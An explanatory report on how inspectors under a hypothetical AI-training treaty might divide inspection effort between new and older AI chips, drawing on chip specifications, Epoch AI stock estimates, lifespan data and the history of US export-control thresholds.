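# How treaty inspectors should divide their effort between new and older AI chips

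## What inspectors would count, and why a chip's generation matters

A treaty that limited the training of AI models would need inspectors to check how many AI chips each country holds, where the chips are and what they are used for. No such treaty is in force, but researchers have drafted one and studied how inspections might work. Any inspection scheme would have to account for large differences in computing power between chips. A chip that ships in late 2026 can do more than ten times the work of one from 2020, and both kinds are in use.

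Suppose a country declares 10,000 NVIDIA B200 chips, which date from 2024, and 60,000 A100s, which date from 2020. The inspectorate's fixed staff can make 100 visits a year. Each B200 is about seven times as fast as an A100, which is a reason to inspect only B200s, but there are six times as many A100s, and together they have more than four-fifths of the B200s' total speed. The country may also own chips it never declared, and searching for those would leave inspectors less time to visit the declared ones.

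Inspectors would count chips because the other ingredients of AI are hard to count. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues define verification as any process by which states assess each other's compliance with an agreement. They argue for basing it on hardware because chips are physical objects and easier to control than data or algorithms. Satellites and intelligence services can show one state roughly what another is building, but they reveal much less about the computations being run, so detailed checks need the inspected country's cooperation.

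### Declaring, tracking and inspecting

An inspectorate divides its effort among declaration, tracking and inspection. In a declaration, owners report which chips they hold, where, and perhaps what they run on them. Tracking means following a chip between reports, through sale, shipment, resale and scrapping. Inspection means sending a person, or an instrument the inspectorate trusts, to confirm that the chips are present and doing what the owner reported. A declaration takes the inspectorate little work per chip and a visit takes a lot, so a treaty could require owners to declare every A100 but have inspectors check only a few percent of them. Coverage, the share of a generation's chips that an activity reaches and how often it reaches them, can therefore differ between activities.

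*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates declarations of ownership from declarations of use. Declarations of ownership are less sensitive, because a list of data centers would reveal less to a rival than a developer's models and algorithms would. Baker, Kulp and colleagues add that a registry of individual chips would help with declarations of ownership, but that a treaty could manage without one.

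Under their framework, inspectors must confirm that the declared uses are real and within the rules, and establish that there are no undeclared uses. An undeclared use can take place on declared chips, if an owner runs jobs without reporting them, or on unreported chips, at a secret site or in an unreported part of a known data center. A party's declared stock is the chips it has reported. Its undeclared stock is all its other chips, including any that someone overlooked.

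Inspectors need different skills for declared and undeclared stocks. A declared stock comes with a list, so they can draw a random sample, go to the addresses and count the chips. Without a list, finding an undeclared stock is more like police work and relies on sales records, power bills and informants.

How to split staff between new and older chips depends on what a violator would do. Baker and colleagues reason that a party intent on cheating will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. The detection probability of the whole regime, meaning its chance of revealing a diversion of a stated size, is then roughly that of its weakest part. Monthly visits to every B200 hall therefore achieve little if the same country could do the training on unregistered A100s. Baker and colleagues add two caveats. Small violations along several routes might add up to a large one, and the reasoning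 assumes that no route requires much more of the violator's resources than the others. That assumption is doubtful here because using old chips takes extra time and electricity, and how much depends on the hardware.

### The chips

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Accelerators come in generations, each a family of chips that share one design. NVIDIA's are Ampere (the A100), Hopper (the H100 and H200), Blackwell (the B200 and B300) and now Rubin, which NVIDIA says is in full production. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also make accelerators.

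Training a model means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it, and nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, while a chip's speed is the FLOP it can do per second, usually given in teraflops (trillions per second) or petaflops (thousands of trillions per second). The draft treaty of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the draft, puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3's training run at about three times that.

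Chips can store each number in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes each number less precise but lets the chip move and multiply it faster, and halving the bits has usually doubled the speed. Newer generations can train models in shorter formats. According to NVIDIA, Hopper introduced 8-bit floating point (FP8) and Blackwell introduced a 4-bit format. The A100 supports neither, and its 8-bit mode handles only whole numbers (INT8), which suits running a finished model better than training a new one.

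Memory matters as well as speed. A model too large for one chip's memory has to be split across several, which then spend part of their time exchanging data. MIRI's draft sets its threshold for monitoring at either the speed of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. The H200 is an H100 with more memory and no extra speed, so ten H200s exceed the memory threshold even though they are only as fast as ten H100s.

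| Chip | Launched | 16-bit speed (teraflops) | 8-bit speed (teraflops) | Memory (GB) | Maximum power (watts) | H100-equivalents, 16-bit | H100-equivalents, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 624 (INT8) | 80 | 400 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 700 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| H200 | 2023 | 989 | 1,979 | 141 | 700 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 180 | 1,200 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
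| B300 | 2025 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 288 | 1,400 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 288 | not listed | 4.0 | 8.8 |

The speeds come from the manufacturer's specifications. They are dense speeds, meaning they don't assume sparsity, a technique that skips multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a set pattern. Some of the listed figures do assume sparsity and had to be halved. NVIDIA's H100 page, for example, lists 1,979 teraflops at 16 bits with sparsity, while for Rubin the company lists dense speeds at 16 and 8 bits. On one page comparing eight-chip servers, NVIDIA gives 36 petaflops at 16 bits for the B200 and 32 for Rubin, so an inspectorate that copied these figures without adjusting for sparsity would rate the older chip as the faster one.

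A product name does not fix the specification either, so a declaration form would need to ask for the exact model number. The B200 in the table is the version for eight-chip servers, and its memory figure comes from NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026). NVIDIA's published figures imply that the version in the larger GB200 racks is about 11 percent faster. The 1,200 watts is NVIDIA's upper limit for Blackwell chips in general; Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputer hardware, gives 1,000 watts for the server version. For Rubin, NVIDIA lists no chip power, only that 40,000 chips fit into a 100-megawatt site, which is 2,500 watts per chip including cooling and everything else.

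### How long a secret training run would take

The time a violator needs follows from a short formula:

covert training time = required FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilization)

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, since they spend some time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent, which they call realistic but optimistic. They calculate that 16 H100s running at 8 bits would take 7.3 days to complete a run of 10^22 FLOP and two years to complete one of 10^24.

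Again at 50 percent of peak 16-bit speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 1,000 A100s 74 days (10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.5) = 6.4 million seconds). The same number of H100s would need 23 days, and B200s 10 days. If inspectors came every 30 days, the H100s or B200s could start and finish the run between two visits, but at least two visits would fall during the A100s' run.

A violator short of time can make up for slow chips by using more of them. Finishing the same run in 30 days takes about 2,500 A100s, 780 H100s or 340 B200s. The A100s would draw about a megawatt for the chips alone and the B200s about 0.4 megawatts at most, so the older chips would be easier to detect by monitoring power use. But the country in the example owns so many A100s that it would have to divert only 4 percent of them, compared with a little over 3 percent of its B200s, which makes the two stocks almost equally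 dangerous by that measure.

The formula probably overstates how much computing the old chips can do. It assumes the same utilization for every generation, but 2,500 chips are harder to keep busy than 340, especially if they are spread across several sites. It is uncertain how much harder. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case, in which developers learn to train large models across scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that verification has to cover small sites as well as large ones. If they are right, a few hundred A100s in each of ten buildings would be a serious concern.

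Shorter number formats widen the gap between generations. At 8 bits, the B200s finish in 5 days instead of 10. The A100s, which have no 8-bit floating-point mode, still need 74, so the newer chip's advantage grows from seven times to fourteen. A thousand Rubin chips would take about six days at 16 bits and 32 hours at 8. Rubin's specifications also list a 4-bit training speed, twice the 8-bit speed, which would cut the run to 16 hours if developers can train equally good models at 4 bits. MIRI's draft counts either the operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so using shorter numbers doesn't reduce the count.

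A limit written as a number of chips goes out of date. Baker and colleagues set the scope of their study at thousands of high-end chips running for several months. They avoid defining "high-end" by today's leading chips because today's industrial hardware may be consumer hardware in a later year.

### What an H100-equivalent measures

The usual way to add up a mixed stock of chips is to convert each one into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same capacity. Definitions of this unit vary. In *AI Chip Sales*, which estimates worldwide sales, the research group Epoch AI divides a chip's dense 8-bit speed by the H100's. It chose 8 bits because it understands that 8-bit formats are widely used to run models and that major labs now widely use them for training too. MIRI's draft defines the unit as 989 teraflops in 16-bit format.

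Epoch AI says that the choice makes no difference in most cases, because speed usually rises in proportion as the number of bits falls. That holds from the A100 to the B300, where the last two columns of the table match, but not for Rubin. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyzes the chip industry, finds that Rubin's 8-bit and 4-bit speeds are about 3.5 times those of the Blackwell chips in GB200 racks, while its 16-bit speed is only about 1.6 times as high. So one Rubin is 4.0 H100-equivalents by MIRI's 16-bit figure and 8.8 by Epoch AI's method. MIRI's draft is inconsistent on this point, because it also allows the unit to be expressed in Total Processing Performance, the measure in US export rules that multiplies speed by bit length, and that gives 8.8 at 8 bits.

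The term "8-bit" would not be precise enough for a treaty, because it covers both whole-number (INT8) and floating-point (FP8) arithmetic. NVIDIA has cut back whole-number arithmetic in its latest designs, and Rubin's INT8 speed is 250 trillion operations per second, compared with 624 trillion for the A100. If a treaty counted only INT8 speed, the newest chip on the market would count as less than half of one from 2020. Epoch AI's wording, "FP8 or INT8", avoids this only if inspectors always use the faster of the two.

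Even a well-chosen unit measures a chip's rated speed, which Epoch AI calls an imperfect proxy for real performance. The A100's missing format also remains a problem, because Epoch AI's method counts the chip's 8-bit speed, which is of little use for training.

### Three ways to divide the visits

The simplest rule is to inspect the newest chips first. In the example, inspectors would use their 100 visits on the B200s until they had covered every one, then use any remaining visits on the A100s. The argument for this rule is that the fastest chips leave inspectors the least time to notice a violation. Its weakness is that a violator who knows the rule will use the A100s.

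Equal sampling per chip gives every chip the same chance of a visit, whatever its age. Of 100 visits, 14 go to B200s and 86 to A100s. This method is attractive for a treaty between rivals because they don't have to agree on number formats or trust a data sheet. But most of the effort goes to A100s, which are each a seventh as fast as a B200.

Dividing effort in proportion to capacity falls between the two, with 55 visits for the B200s and 45 for the A100s. It comes closest to following covert potential, the amount of training that a set of chips could do in secret in a given time. But the division depends on the disputed choice of units. If the country replaced its 10,000 B200s with 10,000 Rubins, the new chips would get 68 of the 100 visits under the 16-bit definition and 82 under the 8-bit one, so a government with many Rubins would have good reason to argue for the 16-bit definition.

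All of these rules divide visits among declared chips. The number of inspectors to hold back for undeclared chips is a separate decision that depends on how many such chips there are likely to be.

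## The world's stock of AI chips, generation by generation

To divide visits by capacity, inspectors would need to know how many chips of each generation exist. Chipmakers rarely disclose exact sales, so outsiders have to infer the numbers. Epoch AI does this in its sales database, which covers NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and the Chinese firm Cambricon.

### From revenue to chips

For NVIDIA, the largest seller, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with the revenue the company reports each quarter for computing hardware. Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip models, mostly using what executives say on earnings calls, and divides each part by an estimated average price. In the quarter ending in January 2025, for example, NVIDIA had about $11 billion of Blackwell revenue. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $33,000 to $42,000 per B200, that comes to roughly 260,000 to 330,000 chips.

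In late 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October of that year. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Epoch AI says the differences could come from, among other things, assumed Blackwell prices that are slightly too high or a wrong split of revenue between the two generations. A wrong split would hardly affect the estimated world total, but it would matter to an inspectorate that divides its effort by generation.

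In most of the 90 percent confidence intervals, the high end is about twice the low end. NVIDIA's intervals are narrower. For the B300 in the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimates 541,000 chips, with a range of 461,000 to 638,000. The estimates for other makers are weaker. Epoch AI first put Amazon's stock of Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million, based on analysts' reports and the size of Amazon's data centers. In February 2026, Amazon disclosed that it had about 1.4 million. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips, while SemiAnalysis put it at about 800,000. Epoch AI favored SemiAnalysis's estimate because it was far more detailed.

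### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI's figures begin in 2022 for NVIDIA, around the end of that year for Google and in 2024 for the other companies they cover. They omit gaming chips and the AI chips of smaller makers such as Meta, Microsoft and Intel, which Epoch AI thinks provide less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. They count chips delivered, including some not yet installed in a data center.

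These gaps barely affect the world total, because recent sales are much larger than earlier ones, but they greatly affect the count of the oldest chips. An A100 bought in 2020 or 2021 doesn't appear in the database.

An earlier estimate suggests how many A100s the sales database could be missing. In February 2025, Epoch AI took the mix of chips in known data centers and scaled it up to match NVIDIA's revenue. It estimated that the Ampere generation had 8.2 × 10^20 FLOP per second of 16-bit capacity at the end of 2024, equivalent to 2.6 million A100s. The sales database has only 1.0 million Ampere chips. Purchases before 2022 explain part of the difference, but the earlier estimate puts those at only about 0.7 million A100s' worth. The remaining 0.9 million comes from differences between the two methods, and neither is clearly better. The known data centers accounted for only about a fifth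 of NVIDIA's revenue, while the database relies on a guessed A100 price of $10,000 to $15,000. Inspectors would therefore not know whether to expect 1.7 million A100s worldwide or more than 2.5 million.

### Shares by generation

Epoch AI's January 2026 table of sales by model ends in October 2025 for NVIDIA, but its later spending estimates cover the rest of the year. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent $15.5 billion on B200s and $32.0 billion on B300s in the fourth quarter, or about 420,000 and 740,000 chips at the prices it assumes. Its estimates for 2026 are incomplete, so the shares for the end of 2026 in the last column below are projections. They assume that the world's stock grows 2.6-fold during 2026, the latest annual growth rate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, from about 20 million H100-equivalents to 52 million. All capacities are for 8-bit operations.

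| Chips | Number (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of world capacity, end of 2025 | Projected share, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Ampere, sold 2022–2023 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2% | 0.6% |
| NVIDIA Hopper, sold by end of 2025 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 23% | 9% |
| NVIDIA Blackwell, sold by end of 2025 | 3.4 | 8.7 | 43% | 17% |
| Other makers, sold by end of 2025 | about 10 | 6.4 | 32% | 12% |
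| All makers, sold in 2026 | not estimated | 32 | – | 62% |

Two-thirds of the NVIDIA chips sold from 2022 to 2025 were Ampere or Hopper, but they provided only a little over a third of the computing capacity. New purchases also add far more capacity than the oldest chips have. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 Google TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates that these have the capacity of 2 million H100s, or six times that of all the A100s in the database combined.

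Blackwell probably still leads in late 2026, and by more than the table suggests, because many of the chips sold in 2026 are also Blackwells. NVIDIA has begun shipping Rubin but, according to Epoch AI, had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

Chips of the same generation can differ greatly in speed. About 1.5 million of the 5.9 million Hoppers are H20s, a version that NVIDIA slowed down to comply with US export rules and sold in China from 2024. Each H20 counts as 0.15 H100-equivalents, about half as much as an A100. Inspectors who treated every Hopper as an H100 would rate the H20 at more than six times its real speed.

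### How quickly the lead changes hands

At the start of 2020, the Volta generation, Ampere's predecessor, made up 96 percent of NVIDIA's installed computing power. By the end of 2022, Ampere made up 87 percent. Hopper's share rose from 3 percent in early 2023 to 77 percent at the end of 2024, the latest quarter in Epoch AI's February 2025 estimate. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress (IFP), 2025) reports that in December 2025 Hoppers had just over half as much installed capacity as Blackwells, the generation that followed. The sales figures above give nearly the same ratio.

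Ampere held the lead for about two and a half years, from mid-2021 to early 2024, and Hopper for about a year and a half, until the third quarter of 2025. The next generation's lead may be even shorter, because NVIDIA now releases a generation roughly every year instead of every two or three.

However, worldwide shares are a poor guide to which chips are in the largest data centers. IFP, an American think tank, notes that in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips, including all the top seven. Inspectors who followed the worldwide totals would have shifted their effort to Blackwell chips too early at those sites.

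The speed of the turnover follows from the growth of the stock. Suppose capacity multiplies by g every year and owners never retire a chip. The chips that are more than t years old are then simply the whole stock of t years ago, and their share of today's capacity is

share of capacity older than t years = 1 ÷ g^t

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, chips more than one year old account for 30 percent of that capacity, those more than two years old for 9 percent, and those more than three years old for 3 percent.

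Growth has since slowed. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Part of the slowdown may be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive. With the total stock growing 2.6-fold, older chips keep a larger share of it than they would if growth were faster.

| Age of chips | Share if growth is always 3.3-fold | Share if growth is always 2.6-fold | Estimated share, end of 2026 |
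|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 year | 30% | 38% | 38% |
| Over 2 years | 9% | 15% | 13% |
| Over 3 years | 3% | 6% | 3% |

The last column uses the stock's actual growth instead of a constant rate. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so it was about 6.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, and the sales database gives about 1.6 million for the end of 2023. Chips over three years old have a small share in 2026 because the stock grew so fast in 2024. If growth stays at 2.6-fold a year, their share will rise toward 6 percent.

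Older chips' share of the stock shrinks only because new chips keep being added. If a treaty restricted chip production as well as training, the stock would stop growing, and existing chips would keep their share until they broke down. Once Rubin sells in quantity, the share of older chips will also appear to shrink faster if inspectors measure capacity at 8-bit rather than 16-bit precision, because Rubin's lead is larger at 8 bits.

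### How long chips last

Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its sales totals because, it reasons, the stock is growing too fast for retirements to matter much. That is surely right for the world total, but retirements matter a lot for a single old generation, and there is little evidence on how long chips last.

Epoch AI's February 2025 estimate, which does allow for failures, draws on two studies. Ostrouchov and colleagues (2017) followed 18,688 NVIDIA Titan chips for six years and found an average of 2.9 years between failures for each chip. Grattafiori and colleagues (2024) reported 268 chip-related failures in 54 days among the 16,384 H100s that trained Meta's Llama 3.1 model, or about nine years between failures for each chip. Both figures include repairable faults, so they are lower bounds on how long a chip survives. Epoch AI settled on an average lifespan of five years,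 with a standard deviation of 1.5 years.

An A100 sold in mid-2022 is four and a half years old at the end of 2026. Under Epoch AI's assumption about lifespan, 63 percent of such chips still work. If the average lifespan is three years, only 16 percent do, and if it is nine years, almost all do. Epoch AI tried both alternatives, and its total for all NVIDIA chips hardly changed. But of the 730,000 Ampere chips in its 2022 sales figures, anywhere from about 115,000 to nearly all could still be working.

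Owners also retire chips that still work, usually to make room for faster ones. They can resell these chips, and some end up with no known owner. Epoch AI says that clusters going offline are harder to track than new ones starting up, and that it probably counts some second-hand chips twice when they reappear in a new cluster. It estimates that second-hand sales contribute less than a twelfth of NVIDIA's total capacity, if data centers keep a chip for three years before selling it. Inspectors therefore could not assume that a chip is gone because its owner has stopped using it. They would need to see it destroyed or follow it to its next owner.

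### Why a small share can still be dangerous

A set of 40,000 H100s running at 8 bits and 50 percent utilization performs about 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second (40,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5). At that rate, it completes a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in 29 days. Yet these chips are less than 0.1 percent of the projected world stock at the end of 2026, and about 1 percent of the H100s and H200s ever sold. They would draw 28 megawatts at full power, or roughly 56 with cooling and other equipment, since Epoch AI estimates that a data center draws about twice as much power as its chips.

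How much inspectors should worry about those 40,000 chips depends on what the treaty is for. Relative danger is the chance that a violator keeps up with the leading developers. In mid-2026 Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run, and estimated that frontier training runs grow about fivefold a year. The 40,000 H100s would need 146 days to match Grok 4. A year later, if the trend holds, they would need two years to match the largest run, and a year after that they would need ten. The same chips equal half the capacity of the largest AI data center in August 2024, and according to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest data center has since doubled every seven months.

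Absolute danger is the chance that a violator crosses a fixed threshold. By this measure, the 40,000 H100s will be as dangerous in 2030 as in 2026, provided they still work, because they will still need 29 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. They may become more dangerous if developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing, because the same chips will then produce a better model each year.

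Relative danger matters most for a treaty meant to preserve a balance between rivals or to stop one from racing ahead in secret. IFP argues against selling Hoppers to China on these grounds, estimating that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power from chips made in 2026 as China. Inspectors for such a treaty could follow the turnover rule and move most of their effort to new chips, although IFP finds that recent generations have stayed in use for frontier training for about four years.

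A treaty meant to stop anyone from building a model above a set level of capability addresses absolute danger. MIRI's draft is of this kind, since its limit is the same no matter how far ahead the frontier was. Under such a treaty, a generation of chips matters if enough of them survive, and could be brought together, to complete a forbidden run before anyone notices, almost regardless of the generation's share of the world's capacity.

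How old a chip must be before inspectors can ignore it depends on the compute limit. To reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, a violator would need about 250,000 A100s, since A100s have to train at 16 bits. That is a quarter of all the Ampere chips in Epoch AI's database, and they would draw about 100 megawatts before cooling. Nobody is likely to gather that many in secret. At MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, about 2,500 would be enough, and even under the most pessimistic assumption about chip lifespans, the surviving A100s from 2022 could supply more than 40 clusters of that size.

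## US export rules: a performance line that chips cross as they age

American export law is the longest real-world trial of sorting AI chips by performance. Since October 2022 the United States has required a license to send the faster chips to China, and has redefined "faster" several times as new generations arrived. The first of these rules was *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports.

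Export rules differ from a treaty. One government writes them, largely to stay ahead of a rival, and applies them when someone sells or moves a chip. They don't limit American companies at home, and a Chinese buyer keeps whatever it bought before a rule changed. They also don't include regular inspections, and in 2025 IFP complained that the government had no effective oversight of where AI chips went after export. But BIS has had to find something treaty inspectors would also need: a number that officials can calculate from a specification sheet and that still identifies the dangerous chips after manufacturers have redesigned their products around it.

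### The 2022 line and the chips built to fit under it

The 2022 rule required a license only for chips that met two thresholds. One was a score of 4,800 on the measure now called Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of those operations. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992 (312 × 16), only 4 percent above the threshold, while an H100 has a TPP of 15,832 (1,979 × 8).

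The other part measured interconnect, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the threshold as 600 gigabytes per second. The rule presumably covered interconnect because large training runs need fast links.

NVIDIA kept its chips under the threshold by slowing their interconnect while leaving their arithmetic performance unchanged. The A800 was an A100 modified in this way, and the H800 was a similarly modified H100. According to IFP, H800s were on sale for nearly seven months before the US government blocked them, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models mostly on H800s and H20s, another chip made for China. Legally exported chips were therefore good enough for a training run that MIRI's draft treaty would forbid.

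Inspectors could conclude from this that a coverage rule should not depend on a feature that a manufacturer can cut back without making the chip much worse for training. They could also conclude that fixing a flawed rule does not undo its earlier effects, because the H800s that Chinese companies had already bought stayed in their data centers.

### The 2023 line: total performance and density

In October 2023 BIS closed the gap by dropping the interconnect test. It kept the previous year's performance threshold, as the National Law Review reported. Any data-center chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 now needed a license regardless of its interconnect speed, including the A800 and H800.

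BIS also added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the die in square millimeters

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The stricter tier of the 2023 rule also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Without a density test, a manufacturer could divide an advanced design into small chips, each with a TPP under 4,800, and a buyer could make up the difference by ordering more.

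A second tier covers chips with mid-range performance. According to Export Compliance Daily, a chip falls in this tier if it has a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. BIS explained that some chips below the 2022 line "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications."

NVIDIA then made the H20, a Hopper chip with most of its arithmetic capacity removed. Its 8-bit speed is 296 teraflops, which gives a TPP of 2,368, 32 short of the 2,400 threshold. NVIDIA lists the Hopper die at 814 square millimeters, so the H20's density is 2.9, below the 3.2 that would also have restricted it.

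### What a fixed line does over time

The 4,800 threshold has not moved since 2022, so the A100 still needs a license, as IFP notes, although it is six years old and its generation has shrunk to a very small share of the world's computing power. The V100, NVIDIA's leading chip before the A100, does not need one. A threshold that stays the same as chips age suits a treaty meant to stop anyone from crossing a fixed limit.

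The line also takes in more products every year. In 2020 the A100 was NVIDIA's best chip and barely reached the line, a TPP of 4,800. NVIDIA's Rubin has a TPP of 140,000 at 8 bits, so a chip now needs only about 3 percent of Rubin's performance to reach the same line. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that the 2023 rule already covered fast gaming chips and some data-center chips slower than those needed for frontier training. Exporters can handle a longer product list with more paperwork, but inspectors would have more places to visit and more owners to check, many with only a few chips each.

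TPP can also mislead in comparisons between chip generations, because the rules use whichever number format gives a chip its highest TPP. A B300 has a TPP of about 36,000 at 8 bits but 54,000 at 4 bits, based on the server speeds that IFP lists. It would therefore count as one and a half B200s even for a developer who trains at 8 bits, where the two chips are equally fast. IFP warned of this problem in December 2025, noting that companies had not yet found how to use Blackwell's extra 4-bit speed for training at scale. As long as that remained true, inspectors who allocated visits in proportion to TPP would spend too many on the newest chips.

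### The H20 and the importance of memory

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, but IFP found that it is about 20 percent faster at inference (running a finished model). ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that opposed restricting the H20, described its specifications as comparable to the H100's, which is reasonable for memory but wrong for arithmetic speed.

A language model produces text one piece at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read the model's numbers from memory again. The arithmetic on each number is brief, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. Its speed therefore depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read from memory. NVIDIA had cut the H20's arithmetic speed to satisfy the 2023 rule, which set no limit on memory.

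Inference used to matter little for building a model, but it is now part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model grades them, and the developer adjusts the model toward the attempts that scored well. Making the attempts is inference, and it can take much of the computing. Developers also use models to write text, called synthetic data, for training other models. IFP argued on these grounds that exporting H20s would help Chinese companies build frontier models, not just run them.

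The government soon restricted the H20 under a different rule. That rule, in force since 2022, forbids supplying certain chips to a Chinese "supercomputer", which KPMG describes as a system with at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP calculated that the limit allows about 2,700 H20s in one place. Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million, so they would have needed around 500 separate data centers to comply. In April 2025 NVIDIA disclosed that the government considered its H20 exports a breach of this rule, and ITIF reported that the change cost the company $5.5 billion. The government later approved limited sales, and then Chinese regulators banned imports of the chip.

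Even the permitted cluster would have been large by a treaty's standards. At 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization, 2,700 H20s complete 10^24 FLOP in 29 days.

Memory bandwidth also changes the comparison between generations. By IFP's server figures, an A100 reads 2 terabytes per second and a B200 reads 8, so the B200 is only four times as fast at reading from memory, though it is about seven times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. In the example country with 10,000 B200s and 60,000 A100s, the A100s have one and a half times the B200s' total bandwidth. An inspectorate dividing 100 visits by bandwidth would therefore give the A100s 60, compared with 45 if it divided them by arithmetic. The better split depends on what a violator is doing. A secret project that begins by training a new model needs arithmetic most, while one that improves an existing model through reinforcement learning may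 be limited by memory bandwidth, in which case older chips lose their value more slowly.

### Releasing the previous generation

In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses to send older chips such as the H200 to China, and it now considers each application on its merits. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies this policy to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is under both limits, at 15,832 and 4,800, while the B200 exceeds them, at 36,000 and 8,000.

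The H200 therefore still needs a license, and the conditions are strict on paper. For each product, the total performance shipped to China may be no more than half of the total its maker has shipped to American customers. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. These two conditions make it hard to sell another chip like the A800 or H800, because a chip designed only for China would have no American sales from which to calculate the limit. An independent American laboratory must check every shipment, though it may test only a sample from each batch. This check is the closest the export rules come to a treaty inspection, but it happens once, before the chip leaves the country.

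The government defends H200 sales partly on the grounds that chips age. "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security," said Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, in the bureau's announcement. He added that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, and President Trump spoke of jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. ITIF had made a related argument that banning the H20 would take American companies out of the market and leave it to their Chinese competitors.

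Whether the H200 was old enough to release is partly a question of fact, and IFP gathered the most evidence on it. It found that 18 of the 20 largest documented clusters still ran mainly on Hoppers in December 2025. In June 2025, xAI's Colossus data center had 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, and the Hoppers supplied over 70 percent of its computing power. Most recent frontier models had been trained on Hoppers, and IFP knew of no published model trained on Blackwells. If Hoppers are used for frontier training for the usual four years or so, that use will last through 2026. The H200 had been out for less than two years when BIS changed its policy.

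The evidence is strong that developers keep training leading models on a chip generation well after its successor appears, although IFP was arguing against the sale and public records may miss the newest clusters. IFP also expected later generations to be used at the frontier for less time, because NVIDIA now releases new ones faster.

Cost points the same way. IFP estimated that a training cluster of H200s would cost around 50 percent more than an equally fast one of B300s, with both running at 8 bits. Most of that estimate can be rebuilt from its figures:

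- An eight-chip B300 server does 36 petaflops and an H200 server does 16, so the buyer needs 2.25 H200 servers for each B300 server.
- At the rental prices IFP uses as a guide, those servers cost 23 percent more.
- Networking costs 2.25 times as much, because it grows with the number of chips, and electricity about 1.5 times as much.
- In a typical B300 cluster, servers are 71 percent of the cost, networking 19 percent and energy 10 percent, which gives a total of about 1.45 times the B300 cluster's cost.

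A government that wanted the model badly enough would pay that. By the same method, an equally fast cluster of A100s would cost about six times as much as the B300 cluster, using the A100's dense 16-bit speed. (IFP lists twice that speed, which appears to assume sparsity and would lower the ratio to about three.) The higher cost would deter anyone buying chips today. But a treaty violator may already own A100s bought years ago, and would then need only networking and electricity. Market price is therefore a better guide for export officials, who control new purchases, than for inspectors, who would have to deal with chips already in place.

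Critics of the January rule worried most about quantity. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculates that the 50 percent cap would allow about a million H200s, and perhaps another million H100s. CNAS (2026), also from a think tank, puts the total at almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice what Chinese factories were expected to make that year. A million H200s is 25 times the size of the 40,000-chip cluster that could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a month.

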